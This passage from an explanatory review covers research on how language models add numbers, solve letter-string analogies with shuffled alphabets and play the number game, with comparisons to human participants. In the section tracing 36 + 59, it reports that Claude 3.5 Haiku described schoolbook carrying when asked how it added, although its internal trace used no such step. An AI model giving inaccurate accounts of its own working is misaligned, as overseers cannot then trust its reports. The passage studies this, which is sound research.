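| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The sums stayed the same, so the drops must come from the words. Models rarely answered the question in the sentence, even at the hardest level, where o1 did so three times and R1 five times. GPT-4o always attempted the sum but got most of the hardest ones wrong. It recognised the task, so its failures look like errors in carrying it out, but the scores don't show whether it mistranslated the words or added the numbers wrongly.

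The published scores for GPT-4o and R1 are identical at four of the five levels, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so the data may contain an error. De Leeuw and colleagues also suggest that writing out long working can make a model dwell on the misleading words, since only the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, ever answered the sentence. But o1 was the most accurate of the four models overall, so this is a weak argument against reasoning models as a group.

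The paper concludes that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning, which goes well beyond its results, since o1 made three mistakes in 250 answers. The study didn't test people, who might also make more mistakes with such sentences, and the instruction to "answer in one word" could conflict with the task. In a single trial, the newer model o3 answered 9496 instead of 40896, which shows that the error was possible but not how often it occurred.

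### A small network that learns to add on a circle

In all these tests, researchers infer a method from answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, instead worked out a small transformer's method from its weights. The one-layer network learnt addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

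The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the other pairs. It learned to answer nearly all of the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The trained network turns each number a into a position on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, so adding 1 to the number moves the position by k/113 of a full turn. The network stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for the second number, b. It then combines the two positions by the standard identities for adding angles:

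cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the position of the sum. Subtracting 113 from a number doesn't change its position, since that is a whole number of turns, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

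The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

One circle does not separate the answers clearly. For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the correct answer 37 scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. With k = 35, that wrong answer scores −0.99. The main network studied used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

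Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Performance got clearly worse when they removed any of the five values of k, which they call frequencies. When they removed everything except these five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The network therefore depended on the trigonometric method, and the rest of its output was mostly noise.

### What happens before the sudden improvement

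Once the researchers knew the final method, they could look for early signs of it. They removed the five frequencies at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. The loss should rise sharply if the network uses the trigonometric method, but barely rise if it relies on stored answers.

For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between then and about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on them, but its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy rose sharply only in the next stage, when the network lost the memorised answers. A test on new pairs at pass 9,000 would have suggested that the network was only memorising, even though it had already built most of a general method.

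The change depended on *weight decay*, which keeps pushing all the weights towards zero during training. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the stored answers do, so weight decay favours it once it works. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks never generalised on this task. With enough training data, they learnt the training pairs and the new pairs at the same time.

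*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, describes an explanation in which a memorising part of a network competes with a generalising part. This explanation correctly predicted that a network that has learnt to generalise can go back to memorising. Du and colleagues' addition network also learnt the rule first and memorised afterwards.

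*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found trigonometric addition in three medium-sized general language models as well. These models represent a number on a spiral that combines its size with its position on several circles. The study conjectures that the circles make addition more accurate, much as people add more accurately with digits than by combining lengths on a slide rule.

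### Tracing 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from simpler units called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers followed which features activated which others, and tested some of these links by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

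The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

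When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace contains no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learnt to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding during training. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

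The last-digit path relies on memory, because the model has stored which digit results from each pair of digits, as many people have. But the model uses the stored fact about 6 and 9 in contexts very different from the sum 36 + 59. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the publication year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

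Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The experiments with replaced features support the last-digit path, but tracing one sum cannot show that the model always adds this way.

A network with two such paths could also produce the base-nine mistake without storing the sum. Given 27 + 62, one path would compute a total of about 90 and the other a last digit of 9, which together give 89. The trace did not include a base-nine sum, so this is only a possible explanation.

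### Unlike a person's method, but correct

The small transformer adds two numbers by rotating positions on a circle, which few people would do, yet it gives correct answers to nearly all the pairs it never saw in training. Claude's two paths also differ from schoolbook addition and lead to the right sum. A solver that adds the columns of a base-nine problem as if they were in base ten uses a very human method but gets the wrong answer. Since a method's resemblance to a person's does not determine whether it generalises correctly, a strange method is not in itself evidence of memorisation.

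How well a method generalises also depends on what changes in the problem. The small transformer handles new pairs, but every angle in its weights depends on 113, so it would need further training to add modulo 100. Column addition is easier to adapt, because a person who knows it can switch to base nine by carrying at nine instead of ten. The working for 66 + 50 in base seven includes the same kind of change, so a model may be able to adapt a method in writing even if the calculation in its weights is specific to base ten.

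## Letter-string analogies with altered alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter of abc was replaced by the next letter of the alphabet. The answer pqrd is not strictly wrong, but it follows an unintended rule, which is to replace the last letter with d. Researchers count as correct the answer they think shows the more abstract rule, and most people usually agree with them.

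The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy using almost no knowledge of the world. A solver needs to know only the order of the alphabet, which an experimenter can change. Suppose b and u trade places, so that the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. The string qrst should then change to qrsb. A model that answers qrsu has used the ordinary alphabet, much as a model might get a base-nine sum wrong by adding in base ten.

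### GPT-3 against students

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, started the dispute in 2023. They gave GPT-3 and 57 students puzzles with six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Add the next letter | abcd → abcde |
| Move the last letter one place forward | abcd → abce |
| Move the first letter one place back | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcd → abcd |
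| Correct a letter that is out of sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort the letters | adcbe → abcde |

In the simplest puzzles, the solver applied the change to another run of letters, such as ijkl. In harder ones, the new string also differed from the example in up to three ways. It might run backwards (lkji), double every letter (iijjkkll) or have an x after each letter (ixjxkxlx).

GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of puzzle, though individual students' scores varied widely. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without specific training.

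Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3's training data might have included similar ones. They wrote new puzzles for a shuffled alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j, r, q, a. They also used larger steps between letters. In one puzzle, the last letter moves forward two places, so xylk changes to xylb, and tnjr should change to tnja.

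On four of the six kinds of change, GPT-3 solved fewer than one in ten of these puzzles. The 121 students who took the test did about as well on them as on the original ones. GPT-3 performed near its original level only when removing a repeated letter or sorting. Both require only deleting or rearranging letters already in the string, not finding a new one.

These puzzles combined a shuffled alphabet with wider steps, and GPT-3 also had trouble with wider steps in the ordinary alphabet. With the shuffled alphabet and single steps, it kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on every kind of change except moving a letter back. Hodel and West take this as evidence that GPT-3 could process a new alphabet, but that threshold is low, since it allows accuracy to fall by up to 70 per cent.

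### Shuffling more and more letters

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) kept the original kinds of puzzle and changed only the alphabet. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets of non-letter symbols. Each prompt listed the full alphabet. They recruited 263 people online, who each solved 14 puzzles. They also tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had to answer without written working.

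The table gives the share of correct answers across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. The columns show in how many further ways the new string differed from the example.

| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

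On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse as soon as the alphabet changed and worst with symbols. The averages understate this difference because symbol puzzles made up about 14 per cent of the human answers in the first column but only 2 per cent of the models' answers.

The near tie between people and GPT-3 in the second column is also misleading, because more than a quarter of the human answers there come from harder symbol puzzles that GPT-3 never attempted. It was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell ran them. People were much less accurate on those puzzles than with letters. When puzzles had three further differences, people and models did poorly whatever the alphabet, so those puzzles barely test whether either can cope with a new one. So the evidence that people adapt easily and the models don't comes mainly from the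 simplest puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the 2023 test with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's results were similar to the original ones, but the people they recruited did better on the simplest puzzles than the Los Angeles students had. Whether GPT-3 beats people at these puzzles therefore depends partly on who takes the test and how.

### Moving the blank in a digit matrix

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had also invented *digit matrices*, modelled on a well-known intelligence test that uses grids of shapes. The solver sees three rows of three numbers with the last number missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. Other matrices repeat one number along each row, rearrange the same three numbers from row to row, or combine several such rules. GPT-3 outscored people on these problems, which it could not have memorised because the task was new in 2023.

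Lewis and Mitchell changed the matrices in two ways. In one version, the blank could be anywhere in the grid, and in the other, symbols replaced the digits. Each of the 301 people they recruited saw only one version.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models beat people on the original matrices, but their accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the blank moved, although the rules stayed the same. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a test grid, so it had not misunderstood where the blank was. GPT-3.5 located it in only six of the nine.

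When the blank comes last, the missing number is the next thing in the text, which is what pretraining teaches a model to predict. When the blank is in the first row, the solver has to work out the rule from later rows. This difference is a more plausible explanation than memorisation of matrices, which is unlikely because the task is so new.

The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's accuracy in a test with stories. GPT-4 and people read one story and chose which of two others had the same pattern of causes and effects. GPT-4 was right for all 18 stories when the matching story came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People were right 78 per cent of the time in either order.

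Symbols hardly affected anyone's score on the matrices, but they gave the models the most trouble in the letter strings. The symbol matrices left out rules about counting up or down, so solvers only had to notice which symbols were the same. The simplest letter-string puzzles with symbols all required moving one place forward or back in the symbols' given order. The models could therefore handle unfamiliar symbols well enough but had trouble using an unfamiliar order.

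### Children and Greek letters

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. The models and people all attempted the same five puzzles in three alphabets: Latin, Greek and an invented list of symbols. The easiest Latin puzzle was "ab changes to ac, gh changes to what?" In a symbol list containing the sequence % ! ^ # ~, the equivalent puzzle changes "% !" to "% ^", so "^ #" should become "^ ~". Each model took the test about 55 times, with slightly different versions of the puzzles.

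| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did nearly as well as the adults on puzzles with Latin letters, but much worse than the children on puzzles with symbols. Most of the children would not have known the Greek alphabet, yet they did no worse with it. The puzzles followed the same rules in each alphabet, so practice may have helped people with the less familiar alphabets. The models could have benefited from practice too, because each prompt contained the earlier puzzles and the model's own answers.

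Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to ten tokens. That is enough for a string of two to four symbols but leaves no room for written working, whereas people could think before they answered. The limit may also have cut off some correct Greek answers, because the models received the letters as names such as "epsilon", which can take up several tokens each. Symbols are less affected, so the limit probably doesn't explain why scores were lowest on them. The results show only how well these models solve the puzzles when they answer immediately.

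Another test used puzzles with a single rule each. The models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, for instance by changing cd to cdd. With symbols, they had trouble moving one place back or two places in either direction, and only some of them could reliably move one place forward. This agrees with the results on digit matrices, where symbols caused no difficulty as long as their order didn't matter.

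### Reading the wrong answers

A model that answers pqrd has found a rule that fits the example, but one that answers pqrz may not have found any. Lewis and Mitchell sorted 184 wrong answers from people and about 150 each from GPT-3 and GPT-4. The examples in the table are answers to the puzzle "abcd changes to abce, ijkl changes to what?", where the intended answer is ijkm.

| Wrong answer | Example | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
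|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows another rule that fits the example | ijke | 38.6% | 5.8% | 22.0% |
| Follows a rule that doesn't fit the example | ijklm | 14.7% | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| Resembles the string, but follows no clear rule | ijkq | 34.2% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
| Has nothing to do with the string | zyxb | 12.5% | 7.7% | 2.7% |

People's mistakes were the most likely to follow a rule that fitted the example but wasn't the intended one. More than three quarters of GPT-4's mistakes, and nearly all of GPT-3's, followed no such rule.

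These are shares of the wrong answers, and people gave fewer wrong answers than the models did. Multiplying each share by the overall error rate on the simplest puzzles suggests that valid but unintended rules account for roughly 9 per cent of all human answers, 12 per cent of GPT-4's and 3 per cent of GPT-3's. The estimate is rough because Lewis and Mitchell chose the models' wrong answers to cover every kind of puzzle and alphabet rather than purely at random. It suggests that GPT-4 used such rules about as often as people did, and differed mainly in giving more answers that follow no valid rule.

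The valid alternatives that GPT-4 found all took the example literally, and people found them too. If bcfed changes to bcdef, the intended rule is to sort the letters, so vtusw should become stuvw. But the example also fits the rule "swap the third and fifth letters", which gives vtwsu. People also gave some more inventive answers. When the example corrected a letter that was out of sequence, some people counted how many places that letter had moved along the alphabet and moved a letter in the new string by the same number.

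People and models differed more when they used rules that didn't fit the example. People mostly applied a rule from another kind of puzzle, such as adding a letter where they should have changed one. The models also added two letters, reversed the string or used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, mistakes that very few people made.

In Stevenson and colleagues' study, by contrast, no adult or child took an example literally, though every model sometimes did. Literal answers made up 13 per cent of all GPT-4o's answers and 21 per cent of Gemma's, which was over a third of each model's mistakes. They were less common from Llama (8 per cent of all answers) and Claude (5 per cent).

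The choice of puzzles probably explains much of this disagreement about people. In a sorting puzzle, it is natural to read the change literally, as a swap of two letters. Stevenson and colleagues left out sorting and correcting puzzles and used only steps along the alphabet and repetitions, for which a literal reading is less tempting.

GPT-4o and Gemma used the literal rule on puzzles where people never did, so their inductive bias differs from the human one. The difference is in how often they choose a familiar rule. People understand the literal rule and sometimes use it themselves, and Stevenson and colleagues accept that it could count as correct. The two studies therefore give little support to the idea that models infer rules no person would think of.

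Many of the models' other mistakes look like rules applied badly or only in part. Claude's most common mistake was applying only one rule when the example combined two. If de changes to dff, gh should become gii, because the last letter moves forward and then doubles. The answers gi and ghh each apply only one of these steps. The models' wrong answers were also closer to the intended ones than the children's. For a puzzle whose answer was llnn, six runs of GPT-4o gave lmmn or an equivalent, while three children answered mm.

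### Is the difficulty counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argue that a solver has to count carefully to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models count badly, so a model could get the answer wrong even if it can reason by analogy.

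They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One puzzle in Hodel and West's alphabet changes qahv to qahm, and the task is to change kwbf in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, counting from zero. It then moved the f two places forward, which gives the correct answer, kwbt. The prompt didn't mention positions or tell it to use code.

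Using code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58 per cent), which was not significantly different from the performance of 196 people. Without code, it did much worse than people. The version with code did almost as well on a new shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had made up, so it had probably not memorised the published puzzles.

Accuracy varied widely between kinds of puzzle. GPT-4 with code solved 80 per cent of the puzzles that involved adding, moving or removing a letter, but only 6 of the 20 sorting puzzles and none of the 20 correcting puzzles. In 16 of the correcting puzzles, its answer followed a valid alternative rule. Over all the puzzles, 46 per cent of its mistakes followed such a rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's sample. All but one of GPT-4's alternative-rule answers came from correcting and sorting puzzles, which Stevenson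 and colleagues left out.

GPT-4's improvement with code could come from the code, the written reasoning that usually accompanied it, or both, because the prompt for the version without code told the model to give only the answer. The counting explanation does have some support from ten puzzles in which the example added a letter two places on. GPT-4 used code to measure the step in only one of these puzzles, which it solved. In the other nine, it assumed that the step was one place and got the answer wrong.

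Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. To change qrst to qrsb, a solver only needs to see in the prompt that b comes after t, and doesn't need to know that t is the twentieth letter. They also point out that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string world, so a program that subtracts positions avoids what the puzzles are meant to test.

Their comprehension checks asked the models which letter came just after or just before a given one in the new alphabet. For letters that were out of their usual places, the results were:

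| | Next letter | Previous letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% |

GPT-4 was also right every time with symbols. If a puzzle required four such steps and GPT-4 got each one right 97 per cent of the time, it would solve about 89 per cent of the puzzles. It solved only 45 per cent of the simplest ones, so trouble reading the alphabet cannot explain most of its mistakes. Such trouble may explain more of the mistakes by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

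Stevenson and colleagues asked similar questions about letters one and two places away. Claude 3.5 answered them about equally well in all three alphabets, but its score on the puzzles fell from 68 per cent with Latin letters to 46 per cent with symbols. Llama did badly with symbols on both the questions and the puzzles, so it may have failed to use the order of the list. All the models were worse at two places than at one, which makes difficulty with counting a better explanation for errors on Hodel and West's wide steps than on Lewis and Mitchell's single ones.

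But in these checks, the model is given the relation to look for. In a puzzle, it has to notice for itself that the letters of the example follow the order of the new alphabet, and then apply that order to another string. GPT-4 could have failed at this stage even though it answered almost every direct question correctly. Counting is probably one cause of the models' mistakes, but not the only one.

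The code experiment is still good evidence that GPT-4 could often find the intended rule, since it gave an accurate explanation of the rule with each correct answer. So when GPT-4 had to answer the same kinds of puzzle immediately, some of its mistakes were probably errors in applying the rule.

None of these studies reports how reasoning models do with altered alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell leave this to later work. Testing such models without letting them run code could help separate the effect of writing out the steps from the effect of running code. The most recent models tested date from 2024, so their failures may not apply to the reasoning models of 2026, especially since o1-mini could already cope with unfamiliar number bases.

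### From words to symbols

People and models gave more similar results in a study that did not alter the alphabet. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) tested 194 people, mostly students, and several models on puzzles that link words to strings of symbols. In one puzzle, "square" goes with CCC, "rectangle" with ccc and "circle" with CC, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". The answer is cc, because an oval relates to a circle as a rectangle does to a square.

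GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) did not do significantly worse than people on the basic puzzles, but this part of the study included only 18 people and could have missed a moderate difference. When the same lines appeared in a different order, the models' scores dropped sharply, while people's did not.

In another version, unrelated words such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug" replaced the shapes. A solver could still find the answer by ignoring the words and continuing the pattern of symbols. People mostly did so, and their score was only about 15 percentage points lower than on the basic puzzles. Claude 3 lost about 50 points and GPT-4 about 60. Without any words, GPT-4 was right about 90 per cent of the time and Claude 3 about 80 per cent, so both could continue the symbols, but the words interfered. People also did much worse than without words when only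 the last word broke the pattern, as when "lime" replaced "oval".

Another set of puzzles depended on facts about the things the words name. For example, "horse" might go with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and only mammals get asterisks, so "human" should go with two asterisks. Claude 3 did about as well as people on all four types of puzzle in this set. GPT-4 did better than people on puzzles that combined two non-numerical properties, answering about 70 per cent correctly compared with about 40 per cent for people. When the number of symbols depended on a quantity such as the number of legs, GPT-4 was right only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

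Musker and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low scores on the number puzzles to poor counting, which supports Webb and colleagues' point that a weakness in one skill can hide an ability to draw analogies. But poor counting cannot explain why reordering the lines or adding a few irrelevant words affected the models more than people. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models show one possible way to reason by analogy, but probably not the way people do. Asking Claude 3 to reason step by step did not noticeably improve its answers.

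### A circuit for patterns in small models

A model that only remembered particular strings could not apply a pattern to arbitrary words. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, examined how three models with two to eight billion weights apply such patterns. Each example had three words, and the last repeated either the first (as in "cup tree cup") or the second ("cup tree tree"). The model then received two new words and had to supply the third. On the first pattern, Gemma 2, the smallest model, was right 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten.

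Earlier research had found three groups of attention heads that carry out this task in sequence. The first group represents each word by its place in the pattern, such as "the same as the first word". The second uses the earlier examples to predict which place comes next, and the third retrieves the word that belongs there. Wessel found that largely the same heads were active after one example as after ten, but that their influence on the answer grew, in some cases eightfold.

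Wessel tested whether these heads cause the right answer by recording their activity while Gemma processed ten examples and inserting it while the model processed only one. Accuracy rose from 17 to 88 per cent. With no examples in the prompt, the same procedure raised it from 1 to 56 per cent, so the model already had most of what it needed before it was given any examples. In Llama 3.1, activity from the middle group of heads helped just as much when it came from examples with entirely different words, and in the other two models it helped less, but still clearly. These heads therefore carry information about the pattern that does not depend on particular words.

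Wessel also looked for the circuit when Gemma solved letter-string analogies. The most influential heads in the second and third groups were the same as for the word patterns, but the first group had different heads. This is some evidence that the model uses shared mechanisms for both tasks, although Wessel did not repeat the experiment that inserted activity from longer prompts.

| | Last letter forward, 2 examples | First letter back, 2 examples | Last letter forward, 10 examples | First letter back, 10 examples |
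|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 89.0% | 17.6% | 99.8% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 98.4% | 64.4% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma was much worse at moving a letter back than forward, as were the models in Stevenson and colleagues' tests. Text contains the alphabet in forward order far more often than in reverse, and next-token prediction trains a model to continue it in that direction. When Gemma had to move the first letter back after two examples, it got that letter right only 24 per cent of the time, but it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Wessel used only the ordinary alphabet, so it remains unknown whether the circuit could find a letter's neighbour in a new order given in the prompt.

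## Guessing a concept from a few examples

Researchers used wrong answers to letter-string problems to infer which rules people and models prefer. In the *number game*, they can express these preferences as probabilities and estimate them from the players' answers. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used the game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) to study how people learn a concept from a few examples. A hidden computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more numbers the program accepts and judges how likely it is to accept others.

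Eight people took part. When they saw only the number 16, they gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. When they saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the program accepted only powers of two. When they saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, they accepted nearby numbers but became doubtful about numbers two or three places beyond the smallest and largest examples.

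When people guess a concept from a few examples, they seem to follow a rule in some cases and judge by resemblance in others. Tenenbaum showed that a single calculation can produce both patterns.

### Prior, likelihood and the size principle

The calculation starts with 5,083 *hypotheses*, each a set of numbers that the program might accept. Of these, 5,050 are intervals, such as 16 to 23 or just the number 7. The other 33 are mathematical, such as the even numbers, the primes and the numbers ending in 3. Each hypothesis h has a *prior* probability p(h), its plausibility before the player sees any examples. Bayes' rule gives its probability after the examples X:

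p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) × p(h)

The factor p(X | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these examples if h is correct. Tenenbaum assumes that the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. If h covers |h| numbers and includes all n examples, then

p(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

A hypothesis that leaves out any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Under the *size principle*, among hypotheses that include every example, those that cover fewer numbers have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows with each additional example.

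Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, so the likelihood of "even numbers" is 1/50², or 1 in 2,500. There are only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so the likelihood of "powers of two" is 1/6², or 1 in 36. That is (50/6)², or about 69, times the likelihood of "even numbers". If the program accepted every even number, it would be quite a coincidence for both examples to be powers of two.

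The prior can reverse this result. If a player initially considers "even numbers" 100 times as plausible as "powers of two", "even numbers" is still more probable after these two examples, by about 1.4 to 1. A third example of 32 raises the likelihood ratio to (50/6)³, about 579 to 1, and "powers of two" then leads by almost 6 to 1. The prior matters most when there are few examples, so the number game is a good way to measure it.

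To judge a new number y, the player adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it:

p(program accepts y | X) = Σ p(h | X), over every h that includes y

The tutorial *The Number Game & the Size Principle* describes the player's prediction as a weighted vote among hypotheses. Suppose the only hypotheses are "even numbers" and "powers of two", with equal priors. After seeing 2 and 8, the player is certain that the program accepts 4, because both hypotheses include it, but gives 10 a probability of only 1.4 per cent. If the prior instead favours even numbers by 100 to 1, the probability for 10 is 59 per cent.

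Averaging over hypotheses explains why people seem to switch between resemblance and rules. When 16 is the only example, many hypotheses remain plausible, and numbers that fit more of them are judged slightly more likely to belong. When the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" has nearly all the weight, so the answers are close to yes or no. When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, the weight is spread over many overlapping intervals, so numbers are judged gradually less likely to belong the further they are from the examples.

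Tenenbaum tested whether both parts of the model were necessary. The full model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, and 74 per cent without the size principle. A *maximum-likelihood* version, which kept the size principle but ignored the prior and used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, accounted for 47 per cent. This version generalises too narrowly from one example. Given 16, it accepts no other number, because the smallest set that includes 16 is 16 alone.

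One parameter of the prior, λ, is the share of probability given to the mathematical hypotheses as a group. Tenenbaum set it to one half. With 33 mathematical hypotheses and 5,050 intervals, each mathematical hypothesis therefore starts out about 150 times as probable as an average interval.

### o1-mini plays the number game

*Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016) provides a larger set of human answers, with 272,700 yes-or-no responses from 606 people recruited online, who saw between one and four example numbers at a time. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the same 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, the reasoning model that could add in unfamiliar bases. They asked about every number from 1 to 100, told the model to answer yes or no directly, and averaged the answers over ten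 runs.

After a single example, such as 15, 10 or 43, o1-mini accepted little except the number itself. People also accepted nearby numbers and some that shared a mathematical property, such as multiples of five. After the pair 10 and 3, people's acceptance fell gradually with distance from those numbers, but o1-mini's did not. After 70 and 15, people and o1-mini both found a rule that covered the two numbers. With four examples, people's and o1-mini's answers were about equally close to those of Tenenbaum's model.

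Bazigaran and Sohn measured closeness by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If p and q are two patterns of answers, each treated as a distribution over the 100 numbers, and m is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ p(y) log₂(p(y) / m(y)) + ½ Σ q(y) log₂(q(y) / m(y))

The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no overlap. It is 0.76 between a player who accepts only 10 and one who accepts all ten multiples of ten equally. The table gives the average divergence between several versions of the Bayesian model and the answers of people and o1-mini. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

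| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with λ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| λ and the amount of noise fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The fitted λ was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. A value of 1 leaves no probability for intervals, so Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relies more on mathematical rules than people do. The maximum-likelihood version fitted o1-mini best and people worst. They infer that people weigh several hypotheses and that o1-mini settles on one, perhaps because its memory is limited.

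These two findings about o1-mini are hard to reconcile. The maximum-likelihood version fits much better than the standard one on sets with a single example, where it accepts only the number shown. It does this by choosing an interval containing one number, which a learner with λ = 1 could never choose. The estimate of λ = 1 therefore comes from a model that cannot describe what o1-mini usually did after one example, so it is weak evidence that o1-mini prefers rules. The better fit also doesn't prove that o1-mini compares likelihoods, because a model that answered yes only to numbers in the prompt would give the same answers after one example.

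Surprisingly, removing the size principle slightly improved the standard model's fit to people, from 0.36 to 0.33 (lower is better), although removing it made the fit much worse in Tenenbaum's experiment. The size principle may be a better description of how people should reason from random examples than of how most people do.

Another difficulty is that each human result averages the answers of at least nine people. If each person followed a single rule but different people chose different rules, the group would still seem to be averaging over hypotheses. Ten runs of one model would probably vary less than different people's answers. But differences between people cannot be the whole explanation, because all the participants in Tenenbaum's experiment showed much the same gradual decline with distance.

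The study also tested DeepSeek-V3, which largely failed to generalise beyond the examples, and Llama 3 (8 billion weights), which sometimes accepted nearly every number. All these models are old by 2026 standards, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer ones.

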